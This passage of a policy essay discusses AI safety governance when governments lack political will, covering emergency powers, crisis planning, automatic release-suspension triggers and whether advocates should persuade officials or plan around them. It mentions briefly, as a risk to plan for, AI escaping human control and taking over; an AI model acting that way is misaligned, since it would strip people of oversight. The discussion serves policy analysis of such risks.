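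The strategy needs less political will than regulation does, but it still needs some. Congress has kept the testing institute's funding at $10 million a year, even though almost everyone involved says it should have more. Capacity that has already been built up can also be lost. The American cyber agency lost over a quarter of its staff in a year.

Expertise also does not give officials the power to act. Winter and Bullock leave out broader emergency powers because the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic showed that a government can turn such powers against a company that disagrees with it. But less than two months after their essay, the Fable 5 order showed that a government without a suitable emergency power may use an unsuitable one. A narrow power like the one in the FRONTIER Act would probably be safer than none.

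In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Whittlestone suggests that advocates look for measures that both reduce AI risks and serve a government's existing goals, but she warns against inventing a connection where none exists. Crisis planning is a good candidate, because a minister who doubts that AI could escape control still has reason to prepare for AI-assisted attacks on hospitals and power grids. The same plan could specify which official may act, which legal power to use and how to confirm that a company has switched off a model.

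Whittlestone also recommends drafting stronger rules that have no chance of passing today. Astral Codex Ten makes a similar case for publishing Plan A, citing the economist Milton Friedman's view that real change comes in a crisis and favours whoever has a plan ready. The thalidomide law of 1962 supports this view, since it grew out of an existing bill. But a plan written years in advance may no longer suit the technology, so somebody has to keep revising it while nobody in government is interested.

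### Automatic triggers

Governments can also decide on a response before they need it. Winter and Bullock briefly mention if-then rules, which take effect only when a specified condition occurs. A stronger version would apply automatically unless officials stepped in. For example, a law could suspend a model's release for 90 days whenever two accredited laboratories found that the model gave novices effective help with a dangerous pathogen. The commerce secretary could lift the suspension only by signing a public waiver.

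Such a rule would reverse the default in OpenAI's blueprint. If officials did nothing, the model would stay off the market, and a politician who feared blame would have to take responsibility for releasing it. The rule would reduce the need for political will, but it would still require legal authority and laboratories that are able to run the test and independent enough to report the result.

The condition can become outdated. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost over $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. Winter and Bullock would let an agency update such definitions, which is faster than passing a new law. But an agency under political pressure could use that freedom to weaken the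 condition without a vote.

Legislators can override an automatic trigger whenever its effects become unwelcome. A 1997 American law cut doctors' Medicare fees automatically if spending grew too fast. After the first cut took effect in 2002, Congress passed 17 temporary measures to prevent further ones, then abolished the formula in 2015. Legislators would face the same pressure to override an AI trigger if it suspended a product that millions of people used at work.

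Governments can also ignore a trigger that remains in force. Under a 2015 United Nations resolution, sanctions on Iran would return 30 days after a party to its nuclear deal reported a serious violation, unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Iran's supporters on the Council could not block the sanctions. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025 and the sanctions returned on schedule, but Russia and China refused to recognise them.

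A physical trigger might be harder to ignore. Kokotajlo wants any data centres built under a US–China agreement to be destroyed if the agreement collapses, so that neither country could resume the race with far more computing power than it had before. Somebody would still have to destroy them, at great expense and when tension was high. Triggers are therefore much more useful against delay and reluctance than against a government determined to go ahead.

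### Whether to plan around governments or change them

People who want to reduce AI risk have limited money and staff, and they disagree about how much to devote to plans that assume little help from government. The best reason to make such plans is that governments may not have time to act. Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, which leaves only two years to pass a law, staff an agency and negotiate with China. A safeguard that ten employees can install is useful whether or not any of that happens.

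Other people argue that political will is now the main bottleneck. Their strongest argument is that companies already leave many known safeguards unused, so inventing another may change little unless someone makes companies adopt it. Shlegeris himself has said that about 40 fairly easy measures might remove much of the misalignment problem, but that he now expects companies to carry out far fewer of them than he once expected.

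On this view, researchers are wrong to treat political will as fixed. Perhaps 100 to 1,000 officials, advisers and other influential people decide most AI policy, and many of them have never had a serious conversation about losing control of AI. By one rough estimate, American AI governance has 3.6 researchers for every advocate. Attention can grow quickly. By mid-2026, about 40 members of Congress had publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023, though most of them had only raised the subject.

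If there is a 50% chance that the world ends up in Plan D, research that lowers the takeover risk there from 45% to 44% reduces the overall risk by half a percentage point. To achieve the same reduction, advocates would have to move about 1.3 percentage points of probability from Plan D to Plan A under Greenblatt's original figures, or about 1.9 points under his revised ones. The dispute depends on whether the research result or the shift in probability is easier to achieve, which nobody knows.

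Persuasion is slow even under good conditions. In experiments published in 2020, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman found that long, sympathetic doorstep conversations reduced prejudice by only about 0.08 standard deviations, though the effect lasted. Officials differ from householders, and an adviser who changes one minister's mind can achieve more than thousands of such conversations. Still, the result suggests that a single briefing will rarely be enough, and that officials need to hear the same warning from several independent people.

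Warnings about AI can also backfire. OpenAI's founders were responding to fears about AI, and their company accelerated the race. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project announcement argues that a government convinced of the power of superintelligence would probably take over the AI companies rather than agree to a treaty that left them in private hands. Advocates answer that warnings are most likely to backfire when politicians hear them without a specific proposal, and that several proposals are now ready.

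Advocates should become less confident if officials who have heard the case repeatedly, from people they trust, still choose speed over safety. Those who plan for weak governments should reconsider if companies keep removing the cheap safeguards that their own staff install, or if Congress passes an emergency power and an administration uses it well. Funders could start collecting some of this evidence now by recording which officials change their position after briefings and which safeguards companies are still running a year later.
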